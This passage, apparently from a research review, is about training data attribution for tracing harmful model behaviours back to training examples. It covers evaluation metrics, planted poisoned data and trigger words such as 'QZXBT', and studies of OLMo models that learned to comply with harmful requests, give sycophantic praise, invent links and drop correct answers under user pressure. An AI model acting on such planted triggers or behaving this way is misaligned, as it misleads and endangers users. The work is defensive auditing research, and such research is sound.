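Checking whether a method ranks planted examples highly is a popular test because it needs only one trained model. However, it measures how well the ranking matches the labels marking which examples were planted. Some planted examples may have had no effect on the model, and a method that correctly ranks them low gets a lower score. A method can also score well by detecting any feature that distinguishes the planted examples, such as the "TY" at the start of the poisoned prompts in the RepT experiment.

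### Predicting retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced, tests the scores against retraining. The experimenter draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, usually half of it each time, and trains several models on each subset. For a test query $q$, write $F_q(S)$ for the average value of the behaviour measure in the models trained on $S$. The attribution method's prediction, $G_q(S)$, is the sum of its scores for the examples in $S$. Then

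$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{Corr}_m\big(\operatorname{rank} G_q(S_m),\ \operatorname{rank} F_q(S_m)\big),$$

which is the rank correlation between predictions and results across the $M$ subsets, averaged over $Q$ queries. If a method predicts the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for four subsets and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

Chance differences between training runs push the score towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary correlation. If $\rho$ is the correlation without noise, $R$ is the number of models per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, the experimenter will measure

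$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

The estimated $\lambda$ for a small image classifier was 3.43. At that value, a method with a true correlation of 0.6 would have a measured correlation of 0.46 with five models per subset and 0.29 with one. For GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the estimate was only 0.39, and the same true correlation would be measured as 0.58 with five models per subset. Two papers can therefore report different scores for equally good methods because one used more models per subset.

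Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two models per subset and subtracting it. They matched the accuracy of the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected for the bias that comes from using few subsets, which let them use 32 subsets instead of 96 on the image classifier.

The test still takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has only 124 million weights, but the collection of GPT-2 models required 8,000 fine-tuning runs, with 20 seeds for each of 400 subsets. EK-FAC, averaged over ten attribution runs, scored 0.464 on this model.

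A high LDS shows that the scores predict the effect of random changes to the data. But an auditor wants to delete the top of the ranking, which is a very unusual subset, and the sum of its scores may poorly predict the effect of deleting it. For some behaviours, even a perfect ranking could get a low LDS. A random 5% of the career-advice pairs caused about as much misalignment as the full dataset, so models trained on different random halves should all be about equally misaligned, and most of the variation between them would be noise.

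### Deleting the top-ranked examples

The removal-and-retraining test avoids this problem because it makes the change the auditor is considering. But the behaviour may weaken even if the ranking is worthless. A smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, so the model learns less of everything, and a second training run may produce less of the behaviour by chance. The choice of test prompts can also make the measured rate fall. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time on every prompt, and the auditor keeps only the prompts where it misbehaved five times out of five. The rate on those prompts starts at 100% and will drop to about 50% when measured again, even if no data was removed.

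All these effects also affect random deletions of the same size, so only the difference between the two results can be credited to the ranking.

### DATE-LM

LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, which Jiao and colleagues considered infeasible for larger language models, so they built their benchmark, DATE-LM, around practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. They compared the gradient methods with BM25 and with the similarity of the model's internal representations, but they did not test every method on every task.

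Gradient methods did little to improve data selection. Jiao and colleagues used each method to pick 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, targeting a test of knowledge, maths or reasoning. LESS, a gradient method, scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 on those tests, respectively, while random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. Representation similarity computed over all tokens scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9, with about half the compute of LESS. Jiao and colleagues ran LESS with a single checkpoint, which had also reduced its advantage in the original LESS experiments.

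In the search for unsafe examples, the average areas under the precision-recall curve were:

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

All the methods except WildGuard used Llama 3.1 8B. EK-FAC needed too much memory and compute for this model. On a model with about one billion weights, its score fell from 0.609 to 0.334 when the data included refusals.

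These scores come from an easier problem than most audits. The target was a set of held-out examples from the same collections as the unsafe training data, so the methods only had to find more examples of the same kind. An auditor usually starts with a bad answer from the model. When Jiao and colleagues used the model's own unsafe answers as the target, LESS's score on one collection fell from 0.724 to 0.006, which is no better than chance.

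For fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues trained models on false statements, such as ones with Google in place of Microsoft, so that keyword search (BM25) would have less to match. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient cosine found 63% of the relevant examples in its top 50 and BM25 found 31%. On FTRACE, Akyürek and colleagues' older collection of facts, the cosine found 26% and BM25 found 87%. Which method found more again depended on how many words the query and the evidence shared.

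### When labels and behaviour disagree

The FTRACE experiment also shows why finding the labelled examples is weaker evidence of a correct ranking than changing the model's behaviour by removing the top-ranked ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, LESS found under 4% of the supporting sentences. Jiao and colleagues then deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. It gave the right fact 29% of the time after LESS's deletions and 39% after BM25's. Removing LESS's examples therefore seems to have had a larger effect, although few of them were labelled as supporting the fact.

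The reverse problem appeared with the false statements. Representation similarity and gradient cosine each found about 63% of the labelled examples. When the top ten examples for each false fact were deleted, the model still gave the false answer to 20% of the queries if representation similarity had ranked the examples, and to 1% if gradient cosine had. An evaluation based on labels alone would have rated the two methods as equally good.

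These comparisons would be more convincing with a random-removal baseline, which Jiao and colleagues did not include. They tested the retrained models on the same queries they had used to compute the rankings. They also picked those queries because the model gave the false answer in all five attempts, so some of the fall from 100% would probably have happened anyway.

The safety experiments raise a similar doubt. Training Llama 3.2 1B with unsafe examples raised its rate of fully unsafe answers on one set of prompts from 52% to 68%. Deleting the 30 examples LESS ranked highest lowered the rate to 54%, while deleting WildGuard's top 30 lowered it only to 66%, even though WildGuard was much better at identifying the unsafe examples. But for Pythia-1B on another set of prompts, the rate rose from 39% to between 42% and 48% after deletion with each of the four methods tested. Removing unsafe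 examples should not make a model less safe, so differences of this size may be chance. The figures are averages over five rounds of generating answers, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

Yu and colleagues later studied why benchmarks such as DATE-LM and FTRACE disagree, using invented facts and changing one property of the dataset at a time. When the number of documents teaching each fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. Repeated facts and irrelevant documents that resemble the queries are common in fine-tuning data, so results from a dataset without them may be too optimistic.

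Yu and colleagues then replaced the usual loss with the log-odds, which removes the low-loss penalty, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, either change alone raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.01 to about a third, and the two together raised it to 1. In their deletion test on FTRACE, with eight retraining seeds, using the log-odds increased the fall in accuracy after TRAK's deletions from 8% to 40%. For the other two methods, keeping only the top tokens changed the fall by at most six points. An auditor who looked only at recall would have thought the choice of tokens mattered far more than it did in this test.

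### Data that the model writes itself

All of these tests assume a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model writes new training data as it learns. Leaving out one response would change the next update, and the updated model would then write different responses to train on. An auditor who deletes responses from the training log and replays the rest therefore measures a different effect from one who lets the model write new responses after the deletion.

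*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. It studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly collects a buffer of records with the current model and then updates the model on them for several steps. The buffer is fixed within a round, so TracIn can score each record over the steps in that round that used it. The behaviour measure can be the log-probability of a particular action or an estimate of future reward.

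In simple games, the records with the most negative scores tended to be those where the algorithm had misjudged an action, for example by giving credit to a move away from the goal. Hu and colleagues deleted harmful records in each round before training on the rest. In the games, this worked better than ordinary training in almost every case, while deleting records at random worked worse. When they used the method to make a language model with 2.7 billion weights less toxic, it discarded about half the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

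This is good evidence that the scores identify records that harm the current update, but an auditor's complaint is about the final model, after many rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a record's contribution by removing one use of it and replaying all later training, including the collection of new data. In a spacecraft-landing game, some records looked harmful over one round but were beneficial over several. Its estimator carries the record's effect forward through later updates, much like the unrolling methods for supervised training, and adds a term for the change in the data the model collects.

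On two simulated robots, this estimator had LDS values of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Correlations around 0.2 are too low to support a claim about an individual record. Leaving out the term for newly collected data made almost no difference, so an auditor might lose little by holding the later data fixed. But the test covered just two consecutive rounds, and Liu and colleagues warn that the term could matter more elsewhere.

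### BehaviorTrace

Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace in October 2026 to test attribution in reinforcement learning on a behaviour whose cause was known in advance, the habit of answering "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The results show that a score can look impressive even when it contains no information about the behaviour.

Nautiyal first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the habit weakly, with 200 steps of supervised training on ten examples, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses could earn a large bonus by containing "QZXBT". Nautiyal calls the responses that earned it boosted, and these are the ones an attribution method should find. Three runs that differed only in their random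 seed produced models that gave "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

A deletion test supports the claim that the boosted responses strengthened the habit. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, leaving out those responses lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Leaving out the same number of other responses, chosen at random, did not change the rate.

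Nautiyal first scored responses by the gradient of the training step they belonged to. With $k$ set to the number of boosted responses, precision at $k$ was:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
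| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size, which does not use "QZXBT" at all, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every attribution method on two of the three seeds. The three attribution methods also scored more than four times chance, so they look successful when compared only with the random ranking.

GRPO computes each response's training signal by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 8, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the training signals are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If all four earn the same reward, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus created differences within groups, which made the gradients larger in the early steps. A method could therefore find those steps just by selecting large gradients.

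When Nautiyal compared only responses from early steps that had changed the weights, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11, because the 16 responses in each step shared one gradient and therefore one score.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response and measured how often a method ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. Random ranking would score 0.5. In one comparison, GAS scored 0.669 and fluency scored 0.724, where fluency is the average log-probability that the model gave to the response's tokens. By that point in training, 82–93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so the model gave a low probability to a response without it. Fluency did at least as well as every gradient method tested alongside it on all three seeds.

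After a statistical correction for fluency, GAS scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. An auditor who had run only the second seed would have concluded that the gradient's direction identifies the behaviour and its size doesn't, while one who had run only the first would have concluded the opposite. Even with the same trained model, generating a new set of responses lowered GAS's score on the second seed from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

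The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone was the only signal that held on all three seeds, and it depended on building the target from places where the model had written the word itself. When "QZXBT" was instead inserted at the start of the reply, the target had a cosine near zero on two seeds and −0.11 on the third. This result is compatible with DATE-LM, where the model's own answers made poor targets, because Jiao and colleagues used whole answers and Nautiyal used only the tokens that showed the behaviour.

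Nautiyal worked alone, with one small model, one algorithm and one nonsense word. Because of the supervised warm-up, the bonus strengthened an existing habit rather than creating one. The training logs omitted the response text, so the within-group comparisons used newly generated responses. A text search for "QZXBT" would also have solved the problem immediately. These limits make the experiment weak evidence about how attribution works on other behaviours. They matter less for its main warning, because a method that can't beat gradient size or fluency here has not been shown to find a cause.

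### Controls to ask for

An auditor should compare every attribution ranking with a simpler ranking that ignores the behaviour. Gradient size is the obvious choice because the auditor has already computed the gradients, and fluency and answer length take little compute to measure. If a simpler ranking places the planted examples as highly, or if deleting its top examples has the same effect, the attribution method has added nothing.

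The auditor also needs random rankings for comparison, and more than one for a deletion test. Suppose the auditor trains 20 models, one without the 500 top-ranked examples and the other 19 each without a different random set of 500. If the ranking is worthless, deleting the top-ranked examples still has a one in 20 chance of causing the largest fall. With only one random set, the chance would be one in two.

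Repeated runs have to vary each source of randomness in the result. Generating more answers from one retrained model shows how much its answers vary, but not how much a second retrained model would differ. For reinforcement learning, Nautiyal recommends several training seeds and several sets of generated responses. An auditor should report the individual results as well as the average, because an average of 0.58 can hide one seed at 0.49 and two above 0.62.

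An auditor should use different prompts to define the behaviour measure and to test the retrained model. In the career-advice case, an auditor could compute the scores from 22 of the 44 questions and judge the deletion on the other 22. The auditor should choose the test questions before seeing how badly the model answers them, and measure the original model again on fresh answers, so that chance variation in the first sample is not mistaken for an effect of the deletion.

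## When has attribution found the examples behind a harmful behaviour?

In two studies from 2026, researchers deleted the examples that attribution methods flagged, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting examples at random. Paulo and colleagues used the career-advice data, in which every example was deliberately bad. Xiao and Aranguri used a preference dataset behind a released model, with no planted examples. Attribution helped in both studies, but deleting the flagged examples reduced the behaviour far more in the second.

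### Bad career advice

Deleting the most influential 20% of the career-advice pairs lowered the misalignment rate by about five percentage points. Deleting the least influential 20% raised it by more, from about 45% to almost 55%. Deleting the pairs that WildGuard rated least harmful raised it only to about 47%.

The experiment included most of the controls an auditor would want. Each condition had 12 training runs, which combined four random initialisations with three data orderings. Paulo and colleagues also repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, and the results hardly changed. Ranking the pairs by loss or length predicted little or nothing. The most and least influential examples also had different effects in two other datasets, one of bad advice about cars and one of bad advice about education.

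They compared EK-FAC with a simpler score, the cosine similarity between gradients at the final checkpoint, after a random projection to 256 numbers per module. EK-FAC was only slightly better, so the Hessian added little here.

The ranking may have been informative even though the misalignment rate fell by only five percentage points. A random 5% of the pairs produces roughly the full rate, so even a perfect ranking might not lower it much.

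Training on small parts of the ranking shows its value more clearly. When the researchers used only 5% of the pairs, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which pairs they selected. They also divided the ranking into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the pairs, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential tenth a rate about 20 points lower. In between, more influential groups generally produced more misalignment, though not at every step, so the scores seem informative throughout the ranking as well as at its ends.

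Training on 1% of the pairs had little effect at first. Those 59 pairs make only about four batches, so training ended before the learning rate reached its maximum, which normally takes ten steps. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the pairs to match the usual number of steps, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment rate seen after training on all the pairs, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

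The reason some pairs have more influence than others is less clear. One of the ten most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another tells a jobseeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The ten least influential include milder failures, such as recommending a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

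The researchers had a language-model judge score the pairs for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting training data by these scores changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation for the remaining differences.

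Part of the answer may be that influential pairs are more effective at training models to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential 20% gave bad answers to career questions just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

### Good and bad advice together

Paulo and colleagues then trained a model on an equal mix of bad and good advice. WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. AUC usually means the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one. By that definition, WildGuard would misrank about one such pair in 5,000, and EK-FAC about one in 12.

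WildGuard's much better detection of bad examples seems to have given it no advantage as a filter. After the researchers deleted the top 20% of each ranking and retrained, the models trained on the data filtered with EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned, even though WildGuard had removed more bad examples. The difference was small, and elsewhere the paper describes WildGuard as changing the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC did.

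If the mixture had 1,000 examples, 500 of them bad, and each method deleted 200, all 200 that WildGuard deleted would be bad. At the 96% accuracy reported for the ends of EK-FAC's ranking, 192 of the 200 that EK-FAC deleted would be bad. WildGuard would leave 300 bad examples in the dataset, and EK-FAC would leave 308. Most of EK-FAC's errors are further down the ranking, where they affect the AUC but not which examples are deleted.

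Because the numbers are so close, the result depends on which bad examples each method deletes. WildGuard selects the examples that look most harmful, while EK-FAC selects those it predicts will change the model most. If the auditor deleted half the mixture instead, WildGuard would probably do better, because it would remove nearly all the bad advice and EK-FAC would miss some.

An auditor who only wants a clean training set could use either method. Training on the 20% of the mixture that either one ranked safest produced no misalignment, while training on a random 20% did. Kowal and colleagues also reduced misalignment by filtering mixtures of good and bad examples. In a similar test in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an LLM judge worked best and a probe came second.

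### Using scores from another model

Computing influence scores on a small model and reusing them for a larger one would save a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues tested this approach with ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient cosine similarity because it is much faster than EK-FAC. All ten models became misaligned after training on the bad advice. When the researchers used a model's own scores to choose which examples to delete, removing the most influential 20% always left it less misaligned than removing the least influential 20%.

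Scores from different models only partly picked out the same examples. The rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on the car-advice data, and sometimes negative on the career and education data. Between two training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85, so even an auditor who repeats the original training, changing only the random seed, will get a somewhat different ranking.

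Scores computed with one model were still useful for filtering another model's training data, but usually less effective than the model's own scores. Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B produced a smaller difference between deleting the top and bottom of the ranking than using OLMo's own scores. Choosing a source model that was larger or from the same family did not reliably help. On the 7B model, scores from Qwen 2.5 14B produced only half the difference that the 7B model's own scores did.

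Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether one model's attribution scores are useful for another. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data affect models consistently across scales, and uses small models' attribution scores to select training data for a large one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* applied a ranking from OLMo 2 1B to three other models, some much larger or from different families. Rewriting the examples selected by this ranking sometimes had a weaker effect, and sometimes a stronger one, than rewriting those selected by each model's own ranking.

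In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), Mistral 7B solved 39.7% of a set of school maths problems after training on examples selected with Qwen3-4B's gradients, compared with 42.7% after training on randomly selected examples. The paper suggests that the selection reflected Qwen's bias towards certain answer lengths. The result comes from a single selection, made to improve maths performance rather than to find harmful data. Still, an auditor who uses scores from another model should test them by retraining the model whose behaviour is being investigated.

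### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied a problem that arose during ordinary training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained OLMo 2 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. To build the preference data, Ai2 collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. It used the highest-scoring answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

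Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but sometimes complied when the user added an instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri tested 120 real user prompts of this kind, sampling 100 answers to each, and a judge model rated 7.63% of the answers as harmful. The rate varied greatly between prompts. A request to spread false information about a competitor got a harmful answer 95% of the time with a word limit and never without one.

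To trace this behaviour, they used their probe based on activation differences. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only one combination, the model after DPO and a formatting instruction, produced any harmful answers. For each request $x_i$, they paired a harmful answer $y_i^{\text{after}}$ from the model after DPO with a harmless answer $y_i^{\text{before}}$ from the model before it. The behaviour vector is the average difference in activations:

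$$v = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{i=1}^{150} \left[ a(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}}) \right].$$

Here $a(x, y)$ is the pre-DPO model's average activation over the answer at layer 20. Each preference pair has a datapoint vector of the same form,

$$d = a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-),$$

where $y^+$ is the accepted answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between $v$ and $d$.

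For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, one for complying rather than refusing and one for length, and $v = (2, 1)$. If a pair's accepted answer complies and its rejected answer refuses, $d$ might be $(3, 1)$, which gives a score of 0.99. Swapping the two answers changes the score to −0.99. If both answers comply and the accepted one is only longer, $d$ might be $(0, 2)$, which gives a score of 0.45. A pair can get a low score even when both answers are harmful, because the score depends on the difference between them.

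Before ranking the data, Xiao and Aranguri checked the vector by adding a multiple of it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 29% on harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, and hardly changed on plain harmful requests. The vector therefore captured this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

They then ranked all 378,341 pairs. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful or sexually explicit, often with detailed instructions about tone or format, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied. Some of those refusals were excessive. For example, one accepted answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

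Most pairs had scores near zero, and the distribution was roughly bell-shaped. No obvious gap separated responsible pairs from irrelevant ones, so deciding how many to delete was a matter of judgement.

### Deleting pairs and swapping their labels

Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with LESS, the gradient-similarity method, and with an LLM judge that ranked each pair by how much more toxic its accepted answer was than its rejected one. They either deleted the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, so that the accepted answer became the rejected one, and then reran DPO. The rates of harmful answers, compared with 7.63% for the original data, were:

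| Ranking | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. The 120 test prompts came from real users and were separate from the 150 generated prompts used to define the vector, so the improvement carried over to new requests.

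The evidence that the probe beats the other methods is weaker. At 3,000 deletions, the judge and LESS both did better than the probe, and deleting the pairs the judge selected, less than 1% of the data, cut the behaviour by more than half. LESS was also well ahead when 12,000 labels were swapped. The probe did best at 30,000, but for deletions it beat the judge by only 0.75 points. Rates after the three random deletions differed by up to 1.5 points, with no relation to how many pairs were deleted. The paper's confidence intervals leave out this variation between training runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

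LESS did worse after deleting 30,000 pairs than after deleting 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy for examples that differ more from the target, while activations capture similarities in meaning that remain stable further down the ranking. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and one unlucky training run could also explain part of the difference.

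Not all of the 78% reduction can be credited to the probe's choice of pairs, because swapping 30,000 labels at random also lowered the harmful rate, by 35% to 4.96%. The probe still did much better, with a harmful rate only a third as high. The random swaps also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.5% to 68.5%, and made it refuse more harmless requests. One possible explanation is that reversing so many preferences weakens everything DPO teaches. Deleting the probe's top 30,000 pairs left the GSM8K score essentially unchanged at 72.9%.

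The paper omits an obvious comparison between attribution and a simple phrase search. It says that the behaviour has no simple lexical signal, yet in the highest-ranked pairs the rejected answer was a refusal, and refusals tend to use stock phrases. Searching for pairs in which only the rejected answer contains such a phrase might have found many of the same pairs with almost no compute.

### Dropping source models

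The answers came from 20 language models, so Xiao and Aranguri could also check which models contributed most to the problem. For each model, they calculated the share of its accepted answers that appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair containing an answer, accepted or rejected, from any of the four models with the largest shares.

The best result came from a variant of the probe that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 vectors instead of their average. Dropping the four models it identified cut the harmful rate by almost 85%, to 1.17%, with no loss on GSM8K.

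This was the largest reduction in the study, but the attribution was also the least precise. The four models had written the accepted answers in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the deletion also removed pairs in which they had written only the rejected answer. InternLM-2.5-20B had the largest share of its accepted answers in the top 3,000, but that share was just 1.4%, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole. Most of the deleted pairs probably had nothing to do with the behaviour.

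This test also had no random baseline. Each ranking method identified a different set of four models, and dropping any one of these sets lowered the rate to 3.28% or less. That could mean several models contributed to the problem, or that dropping almost any four would have helped. Retraining without four randomly chosen models would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Looking for behaviours nobody specified

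So far the auditor has started with a complaint. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviour changes without knowing what to look for. They took a random sample of real user prompts and a random sample of training pairs, and computed a separate behaviour vector for each prompt. They then built a table with one row per prompt and one column per pair, where each cell contains the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

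$$S_{ij} = \cos(v_i, d_j).$$

Two prompts have similar rows when the same training pairs point towards the change in the model's answer. A clustering algorithm called Ward's method groups similar rows by repeatedly merging the two groups that increase variation least when combined, and it groups the columns the same way. A person then reads the prompts and pairs in each block and tries to work out what they have in common.

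One block contained prompts where the model had started using bold text, and another contained short greetings that it now answered with longer replies. Direct measurements confirmed both changes. Bold markers had become about six times as frequent, and the average reply to a greeting had grown from about 20 tokens to 34. A third block contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and now answered, alongside training pairs that favoured compliance. Similar blocks appeared in other random samples.

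The method also found a problem in OLMo 3 7B, a later model. One block contained harmful role-play prompts. When the researchers retested these prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it.

It is less certain that clustering would have uncovered the problem with formatting instructions, and a person still has to notice what distinguishes the prompts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* presents the behaviour as a discovery of its unsupervised method. The claim is more cautious in the version on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works. That version describes the harmful block as a mix of requests with and without formatting instructions, and does not claim that clustering alone would have identified the behaviour again.

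Goodfire researchers later extended this idea in *Anatomy of Post-Training* by testing statistically which sparse autoencoder components differed between accepted and rejected answers. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that predictions made before training explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. The company is building the method into its own platform, so independent replication would be useful.

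The method found some changes that few people would think to test for. On sensitive topics, the model had started giving many more links, almost all of them invented. It had also started praising users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its overall sycophancy had barely changed.

Finding these problems was easier than fixing them. Goodfire says its interventions only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the praise. It had more success with harmful requests framed as fiction. For these requests, the accepted answers often went along with the story, while the rejected ones refused. Ai2 (2026), which published the data, says these examples accounted for part of the model's increased compliance with harmful requests.

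### A specific behaviour and a concentrated cause

In both main studies, the researchers could define the behaviour by contrasting good and bad answers to the same prompt, and the harmful training signal was recognisable in the dataset. OLMo 2's preference data contained pairs that rewarded compliance over refusal, and half of the advice mixture was plainly bad advice.

Deleting examples seems to have helped more when a small share of the data caused the behaviour. In OLMo 2, removing less than 1% of the pairs could halve the behaviour. In the career-advice dataset, where every example was bad, removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate by only about a ninth.

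When the cause is spread even more widely, the same method can fail completely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied the probe method to OLMo 3 7B, which had become more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure from the user. Deleting as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked preference pairs did not weaken the behaviour. That was twice as many as Xiao and Aranguri deleted using their probe's ranking of individual pairs. An auditor can't tell from the ranking alone that the method will fail, because some pairs will rank highest however widely the cause is spread.

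## Why does removing the top-ranked examples often leave the behaviour in place?

Even when an auditor ranks the examples correctly, deletes the top ones and retrains the model, the behaviour can remain. The remaining examples may teach the same thing. The model may have learned the behaviour before fine-tuning, so that almost any fine-tuning data brings it out. Or the behaviour may belong to a set of traits that models pick up together. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours from a fine-tuned model by deleting examples, and only refusal clearly responded.

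### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Ai2 pre-trains OLMo 3 7B, then "mid-trains" it on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and then applies SFT. Rosser and Lee scaled down the SFT stage so they could retrain many times. They started from the mid-trained model and trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data that kept its mix of categories.

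They then picked seven behaviours that were more common after this training than before it:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user.

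For each behaviour, the researchers wrote 100 test questions and a scoring rubric, then ranked all the training examples using four kinds of method: EK-FAC, a probe, an LLM judge, and a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning. They deleted the top 10% of each ranking, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of examples at random. They then repeated the test with the top 25%.

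For most of the behaviours, no method beat random deletion. The probe seemed to succeed with ethical frameworks, but the model retrained after those deletions scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too, so the training run had probably failed to produce an assistant. An auditor who had measured only ethical frameworks would have reported a success. Rosser and Lee also deleted larger and larger shares of the judge's ranking for both-sides answers. The behaviour declined, but no faster than with random deletions.

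The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each 10% deletion removed 2,500 examples, yet the model used the phrase as often as before. The rankings may have missed some of the 50. The judge, for instance, was told to ignore the topic and look for signs such as deference and hedging, which have little to do with comforting someone. Deleting all 50 with a keyword search would have shown whether the rankings were at fault.

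A program can find bold text without an attribution method. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markup from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

By contrast, deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusal. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, but it came back when Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of the refusal ranking to those problems. This is better evidence of a cause than deletion alone, although adding a random 25% for comparison would have made it stronger.

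### A test with a known cause

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model broadly misaligned. They then deleted the top half of each ranking and retrained:

| Ranking | Bad examples deleted | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
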